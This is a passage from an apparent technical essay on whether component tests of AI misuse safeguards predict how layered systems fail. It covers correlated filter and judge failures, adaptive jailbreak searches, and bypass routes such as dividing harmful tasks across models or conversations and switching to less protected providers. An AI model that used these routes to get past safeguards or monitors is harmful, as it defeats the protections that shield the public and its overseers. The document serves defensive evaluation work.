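Even with a complete tree, adding costs can give the wrong answer. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, give a small example in which an attacker has to reach two sub-goals. Step $a$ (cost 3) or step $b$ (cost 2) is enough for the first, and step $b$ or step $c$ (cost 4) is enough for the second. The cheapest way to reach each sub-goal costs 2, so Schneier's rule gives a total of 4. But step $b$, like the reusable method discussed earlier, works for both, so the cheapest attack costs 2.

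They also prove that finding a smallest successful attack is NP-hard when branches share steps, so no known algorithm is fast on every large tree. The computation is probably feasible for a system with half a dozen safeguards, but the developer would first have to know which steps the branches share, and it can't learn that from testing each safeguard alone.

How to combine the requirements of each step also depends on the unit. Money adds up across the steps, and so does time if one person works through them in order. If three people attack the three components at once, they may finish after 40 hours, although they have worked 70 between them. The skill an attack requires is the maximum across its steps, because an attacker who is good enough for the hardest step is good enough for the rest. For skill, the simple calculation stays correct even if branches share steps, because counting the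 same requirement twice doesn't raise the maximum.

These trees can't represent one of the four cases. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues assume, for trees in which the order of the steps doesn't matter, that an extra step never spoils a successful attack. A disguise that defeats the filter but ruins the model's answer violates that assumption. An analyst who leaves out such interference will err on the safe side by underestimating the attacker's cost.

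### Redundant defences

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply ideas from reliability engineering to deliberate attacks. One of their examples is the set of 13 root servers that helps computers find addresses on the internet. In principle, the service survives if any one server does, but how much this adds to an attacker's work depends on whether the servers share defects or can corrupt one another. An attacker who has to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each server needs 13 times the effort of breaking into one. If all the servers share a defect, breaking into all of them takes barely more effort than breaking into one. If corrupting a single server is enough to subvert the rest, the attacker has 13 places to try and needs to succeed at only one.

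Littlewood and Strigini also show what separate tests leave out when two detectors watch for the same attacks. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the probability that detector $A$ misses a particular attack $x$, and $\theta_B(x)$ the probability that $B$ misses it. $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the average miss rates over all the attacks that arrive. If the two detectors' errors on any one attack are independent, then:

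$$P(\text{both miss}) = Q_A Q_B + \operatorname{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance measures how much attacks that are hard for $A$ also tend to be hard for $B$. In an invented example, half of all attacks are type 1 and half are type 2, and the developer can pair detector $A$ with one of two others.

| | $A$ misses | Similar detector misses | Complementary detector misses |
|---|---|---|---|
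| Type 1 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Type 2 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Missed by both $A$ and this detector | | 13% | 5% |

All three detectors have the same average, so multiplying the averages gives 9 percent for either pair, but the true figures are 13 and 5 percent. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that evaluating the two detectors separately is "not sufficient".

More detailed component tests can replace some of the combined testing. If the developer records each detector's miss rate by type of attack and assumes that errors are independent within each type, it can calculate the combined miss rates of 13 and 5 percent without running the detectors together. If it doesn't trust that assumption, it can take the lower of the two miss rates for each type and average those across types, which gives a ceiling of 30 percent for the similar pair and 10 percent for the complementary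 pair.

These are averages over a mix of attacks, though, and the attackers control the mix. Someone who learns that type 2 works better will stop using type 1. Switching raises the attacker's chance of getting past both detectors from 13 to 25 percent against the similar pair, but doesn't raise it against the complementary pair.

### What a test can measure

So far the component costs have been true costs. Testers never observe those. They observe the cheapest attack they found, and somebody else may know a cheaper one. Call the measured cost $m_i$. Every measured cost is an upper bound on the true one:

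$$c_i \le m_i$$

This removes the cautious developer's protection. The largest $c_i$ is a lower bound on $C^*$ if attackers have to pass every component, but the largest $m_i$ can be above or below $C^*$. Suppose the testers who reported 40 hours for the output filter overlooked a method that takes 15. The three components then actually take 10, 20 and 15 hours to bypass. If one method defeats all three, the fastest bypass could take 20 hours, half of what the developer reported. If each needs separate work, it takes 45 hours, 5 more than reported.

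The sum of the measured costs is a more robust estimate. If the attacks that the testers found also work in combination, an attacker can get through the whole system for that total. But this makes the sum an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest attack, and a safety case needs a lower bound.

A successful end-to-end attack gives an upper bound on $C^*$ directly, without assumptions about how the components interact. If a tester gets harmful help from the assembled system in 25 hours, $C^*$ for someone like her is at most 25 hours. The system she attacked must match the product, and her skills must match the attacker's, because a novice who has to work out the method himself may need longer than an expert. If $C^*$ is an expected value, as in Schechter's definition, she may also have been lucky, so the developer would want someone to repeat the result. If these conditions are met, her success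 refutes the claim that the system withstands 35 hours of attack, whatever the results of the component tests.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) compared attacks on single defences with attacks on their combinations. The experiments used image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by slightly altering a picture. Distortion, the size of the alteration needed, was the measure of an attack's difficulty. The attacker knew all the details of the defences.

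One of the defences ran the classifier on three versions of a picture: the original, one with fewer colours and a smoothed one. It flagged the picture if the results differed too much. On handwritten digits, defeating the colour reduction alone took an average distortion of 3.86, and defeating the smoothing alone took 1.57. Defeating the combined detector took 4.76, only 23 percent more than the colour reduction alone.

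He and colleagues also combined three detectors that different groups had designed. Fooling the unprotected classifier took a distortion of 0.11, and fooling it along with all three detectors took 0.18. The detectors probably didn't raise this further because pictures made to fool either of two detectors also fooled the third more than 90 percent of the time. Pictures made to fool the third fooled each of the others only about 20 percent of the time, so an attacker may need to start with the right component to find a method that also works on the others.

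The most surprising result came from small colour photographs, where defeating the colour reduction alone took an average distortion of 0.945 but defeating the combined detector took only 0.601. The combined detector compares results instead of classifying the reduced picture, so it may have been an easier target in some respects. The search against the single defence also probably missed smaller alterations, because reducing the colours removes information that the search program uses to improve its guesses. On the digits, an alternative search method needed a distortion of 7.49 to beat the same colour reduction that the main method beat at 3.86, so a team with only the weaker method would have reported a figure nearly twice as high.

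These experiments measured distortion in photographs, not hours spent on a language model, so they can't provide numbers for today's safeguards. In *STACK*, a more recent study of language models, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a research pipeline that let nothing through under an existing attack but failed on 71 percent of the same requests when they aimed the attack at the pipeline.

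### Objections to relying on end-to-end tests

Supporters of component tests point out that an end-to-end failure may not show which safeguard to repair. But the testers can report the attack as well as how many hours it took. The developer can then repeat the attack with one component switched off at a time and see what changes. This is also a component test, but it uses an attack that nobody had thought to include before. Being able to run such tests is a good reason to keep the equipment for them, but it doesn't mean that component tests would have found the bypass on their own.

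Results are harder to interpret when testers fail. A team that finds nothing in 200 hours hasn't shown that $C^*$ is above 200, because someone with a better idea might need only 30. Herley argues that this problem affects all of computer security, because no observation can establish that a system is secure, even though people can observe that it is insecure. A pass mostly reflects the effort and talent that went into the test. Component tests have the same weakness, but they take less effort to repeat, so a developer can try more ideas on each part.

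Schechter suggests using rewards to set a lower bound on the cost of breaking a system. The developer offers a reward for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. The cost to break the system must then be at least the reward, because anyone who could have found another vulnerability for less would have done so and kept the difference. To avoid overpaying, the developer can start with a low reward and raise it gradually. Sale prices also give an upper bound, since if someone sells a working attack for \$5,000, the cost to break the system is at most \$5,000.

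The floor is reliable only if capable people hear about the offer, trust it and prefer it to a criminal's. For AI safeguards, the reward would also have to cover every route past the system. Anthropic's 2026 bounties covered its biological-weapons classifiers, so an absence of claims there would put a floor under the cost of getting past one component, not under $C^*$. A developer also can't lawfully pay people to commit identity fraud, so bounties can't price routes that require it. And if the developer retrains its filters every day, as in Clymer and colleagues' example, a lack of claims last month may not apply to today's system.

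Herley also warns that a new attack can always justify adding a countermeasure, but no observation can prove that an existing one is unnecessary. A developer that adds a filter after every successful end-to-end attack may therefore end up with a slow product that refuses harmless requests. Component tests can help by identifying a filter that currently blocks nothing, like the text-only filter in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, though they can't prove that it would be useless against every future attack.

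End-to-end tests also cannot compare systems well when almost no attempts succeed. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds against one system and one in 10,000 against another. A team that makes 100 attempts on each has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no success against the weaker system and a 99 percent chance against the stronger one. It will probably report zero for both, although one is ten times as easy to get through. Similarly, Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly protected model as their main target because some of their measures compare how safeguards fail, and these become undefined when failures are very rare.

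Testers can measure the hours until the first successful attack instead of a success rate, but they may run out of time before any attack succeeds. The developer can also weaken the system in stages, as Anthropic did for its government testers, so that there are enough successes to compare. But no customer uses those weaker versions, and the developer still has to argue that attacks that work on them would take much more effort against the real product.

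## Do separate test results predict how the assembled system fails?

The simplest way to estimate how often attacks get past a whole system is to multiply the failure rates of its safeguards, which assumes that they fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the arithmetic behind layered defences. *CivicShield* (2026), which proposes a framework for protecting government chatbots, estimates from earlier literature that 30, 15, 20 and 5 percent of attacks get past each of four layers, and multiplies these rates to get 0.045 percent.

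*CivicShield* also acknowledges that three of those layers depend on a similar understanding of meaning, so an attack that gets past one may get past the others. Suppose each layer still misses the same share of attacks, but the attacks these three miss overlap as much as possible. Together the three would let through 15 percent of attacks, the same as the best of them alone, and the whole system would let through 0.75 percent, about 17 times the original estimate.

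### Correlated failure

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of attacks that get past two safeguards, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their failures. The correlation is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the two safeguards always fail together. The share of attacks that get past both is:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

This is the covariance equation from Littlewood and Strigini's work, rewritten in terms of correlation. If each safeguard fails 10 percent of the time, the first term is 0.01 and the second is $0.09\rho$. If failures are independent ($\rho = 0$), 1 percent of attacks get past both safeguards. At a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 percent do. At a correlation of 1, 10 percent do, so the second safeguard adds nothing.

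The formula is exact for any fixed set of attacks that both safeguards face in the same form, but an attacker who adapts can change all three quantities.

### Seven safeguards on two small models

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared separate results with attacks on assembled systems. Their preprint covers two open models from 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters, which makes them tiny by current standards. Vicuna-7B has weak refusal training, while Llama-2-7b-chat refuses much more readily. The safeguards were:

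- two text filters that look for statistical oddities in the wording of a message;
- two probes, one reading the model's activations at an early layer of the network and one in the middle;
- a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies both the message and the reply;
- a refusal prompt, which adds an instruction that makes the model more inclined to refuse;
- a voting wrapper, which gives the model several slightly altered copies of the message and returns a reply that agrees with the majority, whether the majority answered or refused.

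The attack was an automated search that used knowledge of the defence. For each of 100 harmful requests, it typically evaluated about 720 candidate messages to find one that would get past the safeguard and produce a harmful answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this search against each safeguard separately, against the model without safeguards and against several assembled systems. They ran each test three times with different random seeds, which gave 300 attempts for each arrangement.

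An automated grader judged each answer five times against a written rubric, and the majority verdict was used. It refused to judge 240 of the 8,003 answers, so a model from a second company graded those and counted 167 as harmful. One of the two researchers also labelled 618 answers, deliberately including the hardest cases, without seeing the automated verdicts. The researcher labelled 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders. Using the human labels where they existed raised the success rate against each safeguard by at most 6 percentage points. The published rates may therefore be a little low, but one person's labels aren't enough to confirm that.

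With no safeguard, the search succeeded on 74 percent of attempts against Vicuna. With a single safeguard, the rate was 65 percent for the voting wrapper, 3 percent for the guard model and 72 to 75 percent for each of the other five. The guard model provided nearly all the protection, although a different search method got past it 19 percent of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also tested a system with only the other six safeguards, where enough attacks succeeded to compare.

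### Three ways to measure shared failure

Saying that two safeguards "fail together" can mean several things. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that researchers often confuse. The example here uses two safeguards, A and B, and ten harmful requests, numbered 1 to 10.

Their first quantity measures whether the same requests are vulnerable when someone attacks each safeguard separately. If one search gets requests 1 to 6 answered despite safeguard A, and another gets requests 4 to 9 answered despite safeguard B, both safeguards are vulnerable on requests 4, 5 and 6. But different messages may have succeeded against each safeguard, so this overlap doesn't show that any one message would get past both.

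A tester has to give both safeguards the same message to find out whether they fail on the same input. B might block the message that got past A and drew an answer to request 4. Both safeguards would still be vulnerable on request 4, but this message would get past only A.

To measure the last quantity, the failure rate of the assembled system, the attacker looks for single messages that get past both A and B. He might find one for request 4 after all, or for request 2, which the search behind B missed. He might also fail on request 5 because B catches every message that gets past A. The overlap of 3 requests in 10 therefore doesn't determine the assembled system's failure rate.

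When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the safeguards separately, the correlations between pairs that didn't include the guard model were between 0.49 and 0.65. These correlations aren't strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because repeated searches against the bare model, with no safeguards, had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards was distinguishable from this control.

Much of the correlation between safeguards seems to come from some requests being easier than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the model without safeguards, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. A developer who used the unadjusted figures to decide which safeguards to combine might mostly be measuring how much the requests vary in difficulty.

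The results for shared inputs should also be compared with those for the bare model. Alotaibi and Ahmed took 800 messages that their searches had produced and sent each one to every safeguard. One text filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the messages, so they would have agreed just as well if both had been switched off.

On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 messages but gave almost no protection. Nearly all the messages it blocked would have failed anyway, since its results correlated at 0.965 with those of the bare model. One of the text filters blocked only 295 messages, but many of those would have worked. A component test that counts blocked messages would therefore rank the probe above the filter, even though the filter gave more protection.

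### Predicted and measured failure rates

A developer who has only separate test results can predict the assembled system's failure rate by counting the requests on which every safeguard failed. In the example with ten requests, the prediction is 3 in 10. The table compares Alotaibi and Ahmed's predictions of this kind with the success rates they measured on the assembled systems.

| Safeguards | Predicted | Assembled | Best single safeguard |
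|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna: six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Vicuna: both text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Vicuna: both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Vicuna: middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Vicuna: one text filter and voting wrapper | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| Llama-2: six, without the guard model | 1% | 6% | 5% |

With six safeguards on Vicuna, the attack succeeded on 57.3 percent of attempts, compared with a predicted 47.3 percent. The best single safeguard let through 64.7 percent, so adding the other five lowered the attack's success rate by 7.4 points rather than the predicted 17.4. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. On Llama-2, the six safeguards let through 6.3 percent, compared with a predicted 1.3 percent. Each of these gaps was larger than chance would readily explain.

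The prediction already allows for correlated failures, because it counts actual overlaps. Multiplying the six separate success rates on Vicuna would have given about 14 percent, a quarter of the true figure. Assuming independence would therefore have caused a much larger error here than the one that remains after counting overlaps.

A cruder rule, that each system is as strong as its best safeguard, would have come closer to the measured rate in all six rows. Where it was too optimistic, it was off by less than 3 points. It resembles the cautious rule of reporting only the time needed to beat the strongest component. But Vicuna was an easy test of the rule, because most of the safeguards there hardly affected the attack. The rule might do worse with several strong safeguards that catch different things.

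The complete system, with all seven safeguards, blocked too many attacks for a useful comparison of predicted and actual success rates. On Vicuna, the attack succeeded in 2.3 percent of attempts. The prediction was 1.7 percent, and the rate against the guard model alone was 3 percent. These rates differ by only a few attempts in 300. On Llama-2, none of the 300 attempts succeeded, and the prediction was 0.3 percent. The system with six weak safeguards gave the clearest results, but commercial systems are probably more like the complete system.

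### Search noise or interaction

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between safeguards, which separate tests can't detect. The gaps could also arise because the prediction requires several searches to succeed on the same request, while the attack on the assembled system needs only one to succeed.

Suppose a search has a 90 percent chance of getting an answer to a certain request against any of the safeguards. One search against the assembled system then also has a 90 percent chance of success. But the prediction includes the request only if six separate searches all succeed, which has a probability of 53 percent. The more components a developer tests, the more requests are left out of the prediction by chance.

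The searches against the bare model show how large this effect could be. The following calculation isn't in the paper, but it uses the paper's formula and figures. A single search succeeded on 74 percent of requests, and two searches had a correlation of 0.62. The share on which both succeed should be:

$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67$$

Two runs against a model with no safeguards would both succeed on only 67 percent of requests, 7 points lower than the rate for a single run. The predicted rates for the four pairs were 59 to 67 percent, and the measured rates were 7 to 9 points higher. Much of that gap could appear even if the safeguards had no effect on one another.

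A rougher calculation for the six-safeguard system uses Alotaibi and Ahmed's fitted model of how much the requests vary in difficulty. If six searches against bare Vicuna followed that model, all six would succeed on about 48 percent of requests, close to the 47.3 percent predicted for six safeguards. The same calculation for Llama-2 gives about 1 percent, compared with a prediction of 1.3 percent. These figures are weak evidence on their own, because the model underestimates how strongly results agree on Vicuna, which probably makes the Vicuna figure a little low, and because the repeated searches on Llama-2 agreed with each other very unevenly. Interaction may still account for some of the gap.

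The result for the two text filters is harder to explain by interaction. Their measured rate was 7 points above the prediction, but on the 800 messages from Vicuna, one filter blocked none and the other blocked 7, so they had little opportunity to interfere with each other.

The comparison also depends on how much searching each test involved. Each search against a safeguard started from the messages found by the search against the bare model. The paper doesn't give a separate search budget for the assembled systems. If an assembled system received the same effort as each component, the comparison was between one search of the whole system and several searches of its parts. If it received more, the extra effort alone could have raised its failure rate.

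Researchers could separate the explanations by running several searches against each component and counting a request as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. They would run the same number of searches against the assembled system and count the results the same way. If the gap disappeared, it came from search noise, and developers could reduce it by testing components more thoroughly. If it remained, developers would have to attack the assembled system to find it. Alotaibi and Ahmed have published the results for each request in all three repetitions, so a small version of this analysis is already possible.

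In an earlier version of their paper, the error ran in the opposite direction, and separate tests overestimated how often attacks would succeed. The tests predicted that attacks would get past the six safeguards on Vicuna for 19 percent of requests, but the attack on the assembled system succeeded on none because its search found no single message that passed all six at once.

The later version used different thresholds for the filters and probes, set on separate text instead of on the harmless requests in the test. With these, attacks got past one text filter far more often, which would also make the combined system easier to beat. The later version also fixed a flaw in how the searches were randomised, and it warns that a search which discards blocked attempts can give up too early and make a system look stronger than it is. It isn't clear how much each of these contributed to the change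 in results. The first result suggested that separate tests underestimate the system's security, and the second suggested that they overestimate it. Neither version establishes a correction that developers could apply to their own component results.

### False refusals

The evidence that safeguards interact is much stronger for harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave each safeguard 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Vicuna without safeguards refused 8. The separate tests predict that the assembled system would refuse 60, the number that at least one safeguard refused, but it refused 83.

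Twenty-three of those were requests that no safeguard had refused alone. This test had no attacker, so luck in a search can't explain them, and the result was the same in all three repetitions. The earlier version of the paper found a similar gap, with 81 refusals compared with a predicted 52, even though its result for attacks was in the opposite direction.

The likely reason is that some safeguards change what the others receive. The refusal prompt changes the model's instructions, and the voting wrapper replaces one message with several altered copies. The probes then read the activations of a model that is behaving differently. Testing each safeguard separately with an ordinary model behind it does not create those conditions.

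This interaction makes the system stricter. If it affects harmful requests in the same way, it should make attacks harder, so it probably doesn't explain why some assembled systems failed more often than predicted. An attacker could still find messages that exploit some other interaction, but the false refusals aren't evidence of one.

The error also affects which safeguards are worth adding. On Vicuna, the guard model alone refused 26 of 100 harmless requests and let through 3 percent of attacks. Adding the other six safeguards raised false refusals to 83 and reduced successful attacks to 2.3 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On another 400 requests from a benchmark for excessive refusals, the complete system refused 398, compared with about 360 predicted from separate tests.

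The same interaction might occur with Llama-2, but this comparison couldn't detect it. The bare model refused half of the 100 harmless requests, and the separate tests predicted that the complete system would refuse all of them, which it did. No interaction could have raised refusals above that prediction.

No company could sell an assistant that refuses 83 of 100 harmless requests. Developers presumably adjust their safeguards together until customers can tolerate the result. This would remove many refusals but might also let more attacks through. Separate tests of each safeguard would have to use the adjusted settings.

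### A comparison on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between an assembled system's predicted and actual failure rates on current commercial systems. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured correlated failures with much newer models, though in a different setting, where safeguards check actions that an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. Yang tested the safeguards on 1,119 actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block.

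One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text. The others were language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models from Anthropic. All the safeguards assessed the same fixed actions, so the study measures whether they fail on the same input. No attacker adapted the actions to get past them.

| Safeguards | Separate miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
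|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two Claude judges both missed the same action nearly five times as often as the product of their separate miss rates predicts. By the formula above, their failures had a correlation of about 0.43. For the rules and Claude Opus, multiplying the separate miss rates predicted how often both missed the same action almost exactly, even though the rules missed more actions than either judge.

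Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

Here $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the measured rate at which all the safeguards miss, and $g$ is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. Two independent safeguards have a value of 2. The two Claude judges in the table have a value of $\ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105$, or about 1.3. Across all pairs, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, while the rules with one judge were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. A DeepSeek judge shared failures with GPT-5.5 and the Claude models about as strongly as the Claude models did with one another.

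The measure describes how failures overlap and can be high even for a poor safeguard. The rules missed 53 percent of the dangerous actions in a group of cloud and software-supply actions they weren't designed for. Even if their failures are independent of a judge's, rules like these still let through about half of the dangerous actions the judge misses.

Yang also found that improving one component did not improve the combined system. Adding a set of rules for cloud services lowered the miss rate of the rules alone from 13.4 to 10 percent. But every combination of three judges already blocked the additional actions these rules caught, so adding them to such a combination blocked nothing more.

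The individual miss rates also varied more between collections than the pattern of overlap did. Claude Opus had 48 misses out of 560 in one collection and 72 in another, though both should have used the same version. Claude Sonnet's misses ranged from 21 to 95, mostly because the versions differed. But in each collection, pairs of judges shared many failures, and the rules shared few with any judge. A developer might therefore be able to keep using what it learns about which safeguards to combine, even if it has to measure their failure rates again after every update.

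The judges could refer an action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it, and five of Yang's conclusions also depended on whether a referral counted as a catch or a miss. GPT-5.5 referred 47 dangerous actions, so it missed 1.4 percent of all dangerous actions if referrals count as catches and 9.8 percent if they count as misses. The right choice depends on whether somebody reviews the referrals, which a test of the judge alone can't show.

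The good result for the rules warrants caution. Yang's planned statistical tests could have established independence but didn't. The main collections of actions also came from the project that produced the rules. On 558 risky commands from another team, where every safeguard missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Much of the remaining overlap seemed to arise because some commands were harder to recognise, as with the requests in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment.

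In Yang's setting, a developer can still calculate the combined miss rate from separate tests. No safeguard changes another's input, so the developer can record each safeguard's verdict on every action and count the actions that all of them missed. Running the safeguards together would matter if an attacker could rewrite an action after each failure. Yang warns that a score near 2 gives no assurance against such an attacker, who can target the cases that both safeguards miss.

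## Does an attacker have to pass every tested component?

The lower bound on the cost of the cheapest bypass, $C^* \ge \max_i c_i$, is reliable only if attackers must pass every component. Extra routes don't affect the upper bound in the same way. They can lower $C^*$ but never raise it, so if $C^*$ was below the sum of the component costs before, it still is. But a developer who wants to show that its safeguards delay attackers needs the lower bound.

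An attacker can get around a tested component in at least four ways, even if the component works as well as its test showed. The attacker can go to a less protected provider, divide a task so that no single exchange looks harmful, use another product with fewer safeguards, or replace a banned account.

### How to map routes

Engineers who protect physical sites have the same problem. Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, warns that a checklist of guards and security technologies doesn't show how effective a whole system is. Its PathTrace software instead searches for the quickest, stealthiest and most vulnerable paths through a site. Snell's *Path ANalysis* describes a simpler program for training courses. It generates every path through a diagram of the site and calculates the probability that guards would interrupt an intruder on each one. It then keeps the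 path with the lowest probability, so a stronger fence on some other path doesn't change the result.

Like Schneier's attack trees, such a diagram can leave out a route. According to a report by Sandia National Laboratories (2005), earlier methods assessed computer security and physical security separately, so they did not model attacks that combined the two, such as hackers disabling a sensor before a break-in.

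In computer security, the usual tool is the attack graph. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such methods, traces the term to work by Phillips and Swiler in 1998. Each point in the graph is a possible state of the system during an attack, and each arrow is a step to another state. If every arrow has a cost, the cheapest attack is the path from the start to the goal with the lowest total cost. *SPEAR* (2025), a tool for protecting networks, treats hardening as either removing every path to the goal or raising the attacker's minimum cost.

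Here is a small graph for an AI model, with invented prices. The attacker starts with no account. A partner company sells its own product built on the same model.

| Step | From | To | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the identity check | No account | Main product | 5 |
| Defeat the main filters | Main product | Harmful help | 40 |
| Divide the task and combine the answers | Main product | Harmful help | 30 |
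| Open an account with the partner | No account | Partner's product | 3 |
| Defeat the partner's filters | Partner's product | Harmful help | 15 |

The attacker needs a total of 45 hours to defeat the main filters, 35 to get past the system by dividing the task, or 18 to go through the partner. The partner is therefore the fastest route, although a perfectly accurate test of the main filters would give a figure of 40 hours.

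Suppose the developer improves the main filters so that they take 80 hours to defeat. The three routes then take 85, 35 and 18 hours, so the minimum is still 18. If the developer also shuts down the partner's product, the minimum rises only to 35, and the fastest route still doesn't go through the improved filters.

To raise the original minimum to 45 hours, the developer could leave the main filters unchanged, add 10 hours to its identity check and get the partner to add 27 hours to the partner's safeguards. The identity check is worth spending money on because two of the three routes pass through it.

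### Going to another provider

When one company's model refuses a request, the attacker can ask another company's model. The first company's refusal training and filters have passed their tests, but improving them further won't stop this, because the second request never goes through them.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, asked seven models 50 harmful multiple-choice biology questions. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered correctly 1.3 percent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.7 percent. The comparison is biased in Claude's favor because the researchers had kept only questions that Claude models refused. These models are also out of date, but the price of a jailbreak still varied widely between providers in Timm and colleagues' 2026 tests.

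The route is useful only if the other model is capable enough. A novice who gets a wrong answer from a weak model may be worse off than one who gets a refusal. Brown and colleagues therefore also discarded questions that weak, freely downloadable models could usually answer. But an attacker who fails with such a model alone may still find a use for it.

### Dividing the task

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that two models can together produce something harmful that neither would produce alone. One task, which had 300 variations, was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. A capable model that refuses harmful requests did the difficult but harmless part, and a weaker, more compliant model did the easy but harmful part.

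Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the capable models used, never completed the task alone. The table gives the success rates of three weaker models. For each model alone, it shows the better result from two methods.

| Weaker model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

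A test of Claude's refusal training would find nothing wrong here, since Claude refused the harmful requests and answered harmless ones. A filter that examined each exchange would also be right to let it through, so the developer has no faulty component to repair.

The experiment is limited because GPT-4, rather than security experts, judged the programs, and another model had written the tasks. Jones and colleagues also did not try very hard to jailbreak Claude, so dividing the task may not have been the easiest way past the safeguards. But they point out that attackers could still divide tasks even if jailbreaks became impossible.

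Dividing a task seems to help most against well-protected models. In Brown and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, the best of four jailbreak methods got correct answers from GPT-5 on 18.7 percent of the biology questions, while dividing the questions got 50.6 percent. Dividing them added only a few points for o3-mini, an OpenAI model that scored 77.7 percent when asked directly. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, but the weak model that combines the partial answers can guess. The fair baseline for the 50.6 percent is therefore the weak model alone, which scored close to chance, rather than GPT-5's 1.3 percent when asked directly.

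An attacker can also divide a task among separate conversations with one model. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested this with nine models on two harmful tasks. An attempt counted as successful if the combined results earned at least half the points on a checklist. Success averaged 18.7 percent when the whole task was in one message, 26 percent when it was spread over one conversation, and 37.4 percent when each part had its own conversation. For two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, dividing the task made no meaningful difference.

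### Monitoring more than one exchange

Developers can look for divided tasks by having a monitor examine several exchanges together. Isak and Dressman's detector uses an expert-written list of the pieces each kind of attack requires. After each conversation, a language model marks which pieces the assistant produced. The detector adds them to a permanent inventory for that user and raises an alarm when the inventory contains enough pieces of any one attack. The detector can't recognise an attack that the experts left off the list.

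In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar requests from all accounts and passes a group to a language model for review if enough of the requests in it look suspicious. They tested it on attacks in which a weak model divided cybersecurity exercises among stronger agents, each of which saw only a small part. The weak model solved none of the hard exercises alone, but 37 to 40 percent with the agents' help.

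In all three studies, monitors did better when they considered more of the attacker's activity.

| Study | Narrow view | Wide view |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2025 | One request: AUC 0.71 | One user's most suspicious requests: AUC 0.86 |
| Isak and Dressman | One conversation: 44.6% of attacks caught | All of one user's conversations: 75.0% caught |
| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | One agent's activity: 55% caught | Similar activity across accounts: 65.8% caught |

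AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The last row comes from a test with 100 times as much harmless traffic as harmful traffic, where both monitors wrongly refused 1.47 percent of harmless conversations. With 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, that rate produces about 400 false refusals. With only ten times as much harmless traffic, the wider monitor caught over 80 percent of attacks, at a somewhat higher rate of false refusals. Real services presumably have far more than 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, so the wider monitor's advantage may be smaller in practice.

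A component test could miss all of this. Of the alarms that Isak and Dressman's single-conversation detector raised, 96.2 percent were correct, and a developer who tested it only on attacks within one conversation might conclude that it was excellent.

### Using a less protected product

The partner's product in the worked graph has fewer safeguards than the main product. A developer may also offer older models, special access for some customers, or a service that lets customers retrain a model on their own data. Tests of the main product's filters don't apply where those filters aren't installed.

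There is less evidence about attackers switching to a less protected product. The closest figures come from the 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent of the harmful questions when asked directly, GPT-4o answered 42 percent and o3-mini answered 77.7 percent. An attacker whom GPT-5 refused could have tried o3-mini wherever OpenAI still offered it. But these are different models, so the figures don't measure how much easier it is to misuse the same model through a less protected product.

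Brown and colleagues note that modest additional training can remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download. A developer that retrains a model for a customer has more control, because it can inspect the customer's data and keep its filters around the new model. But it still can't assume that an earlier test of the refusal training applies to the customer's version.

The developer can check for this route fairly easily, because it knows which products it sells and can run the same attacks on each of them. It may need a partner's permission to test a product that the partner operates.

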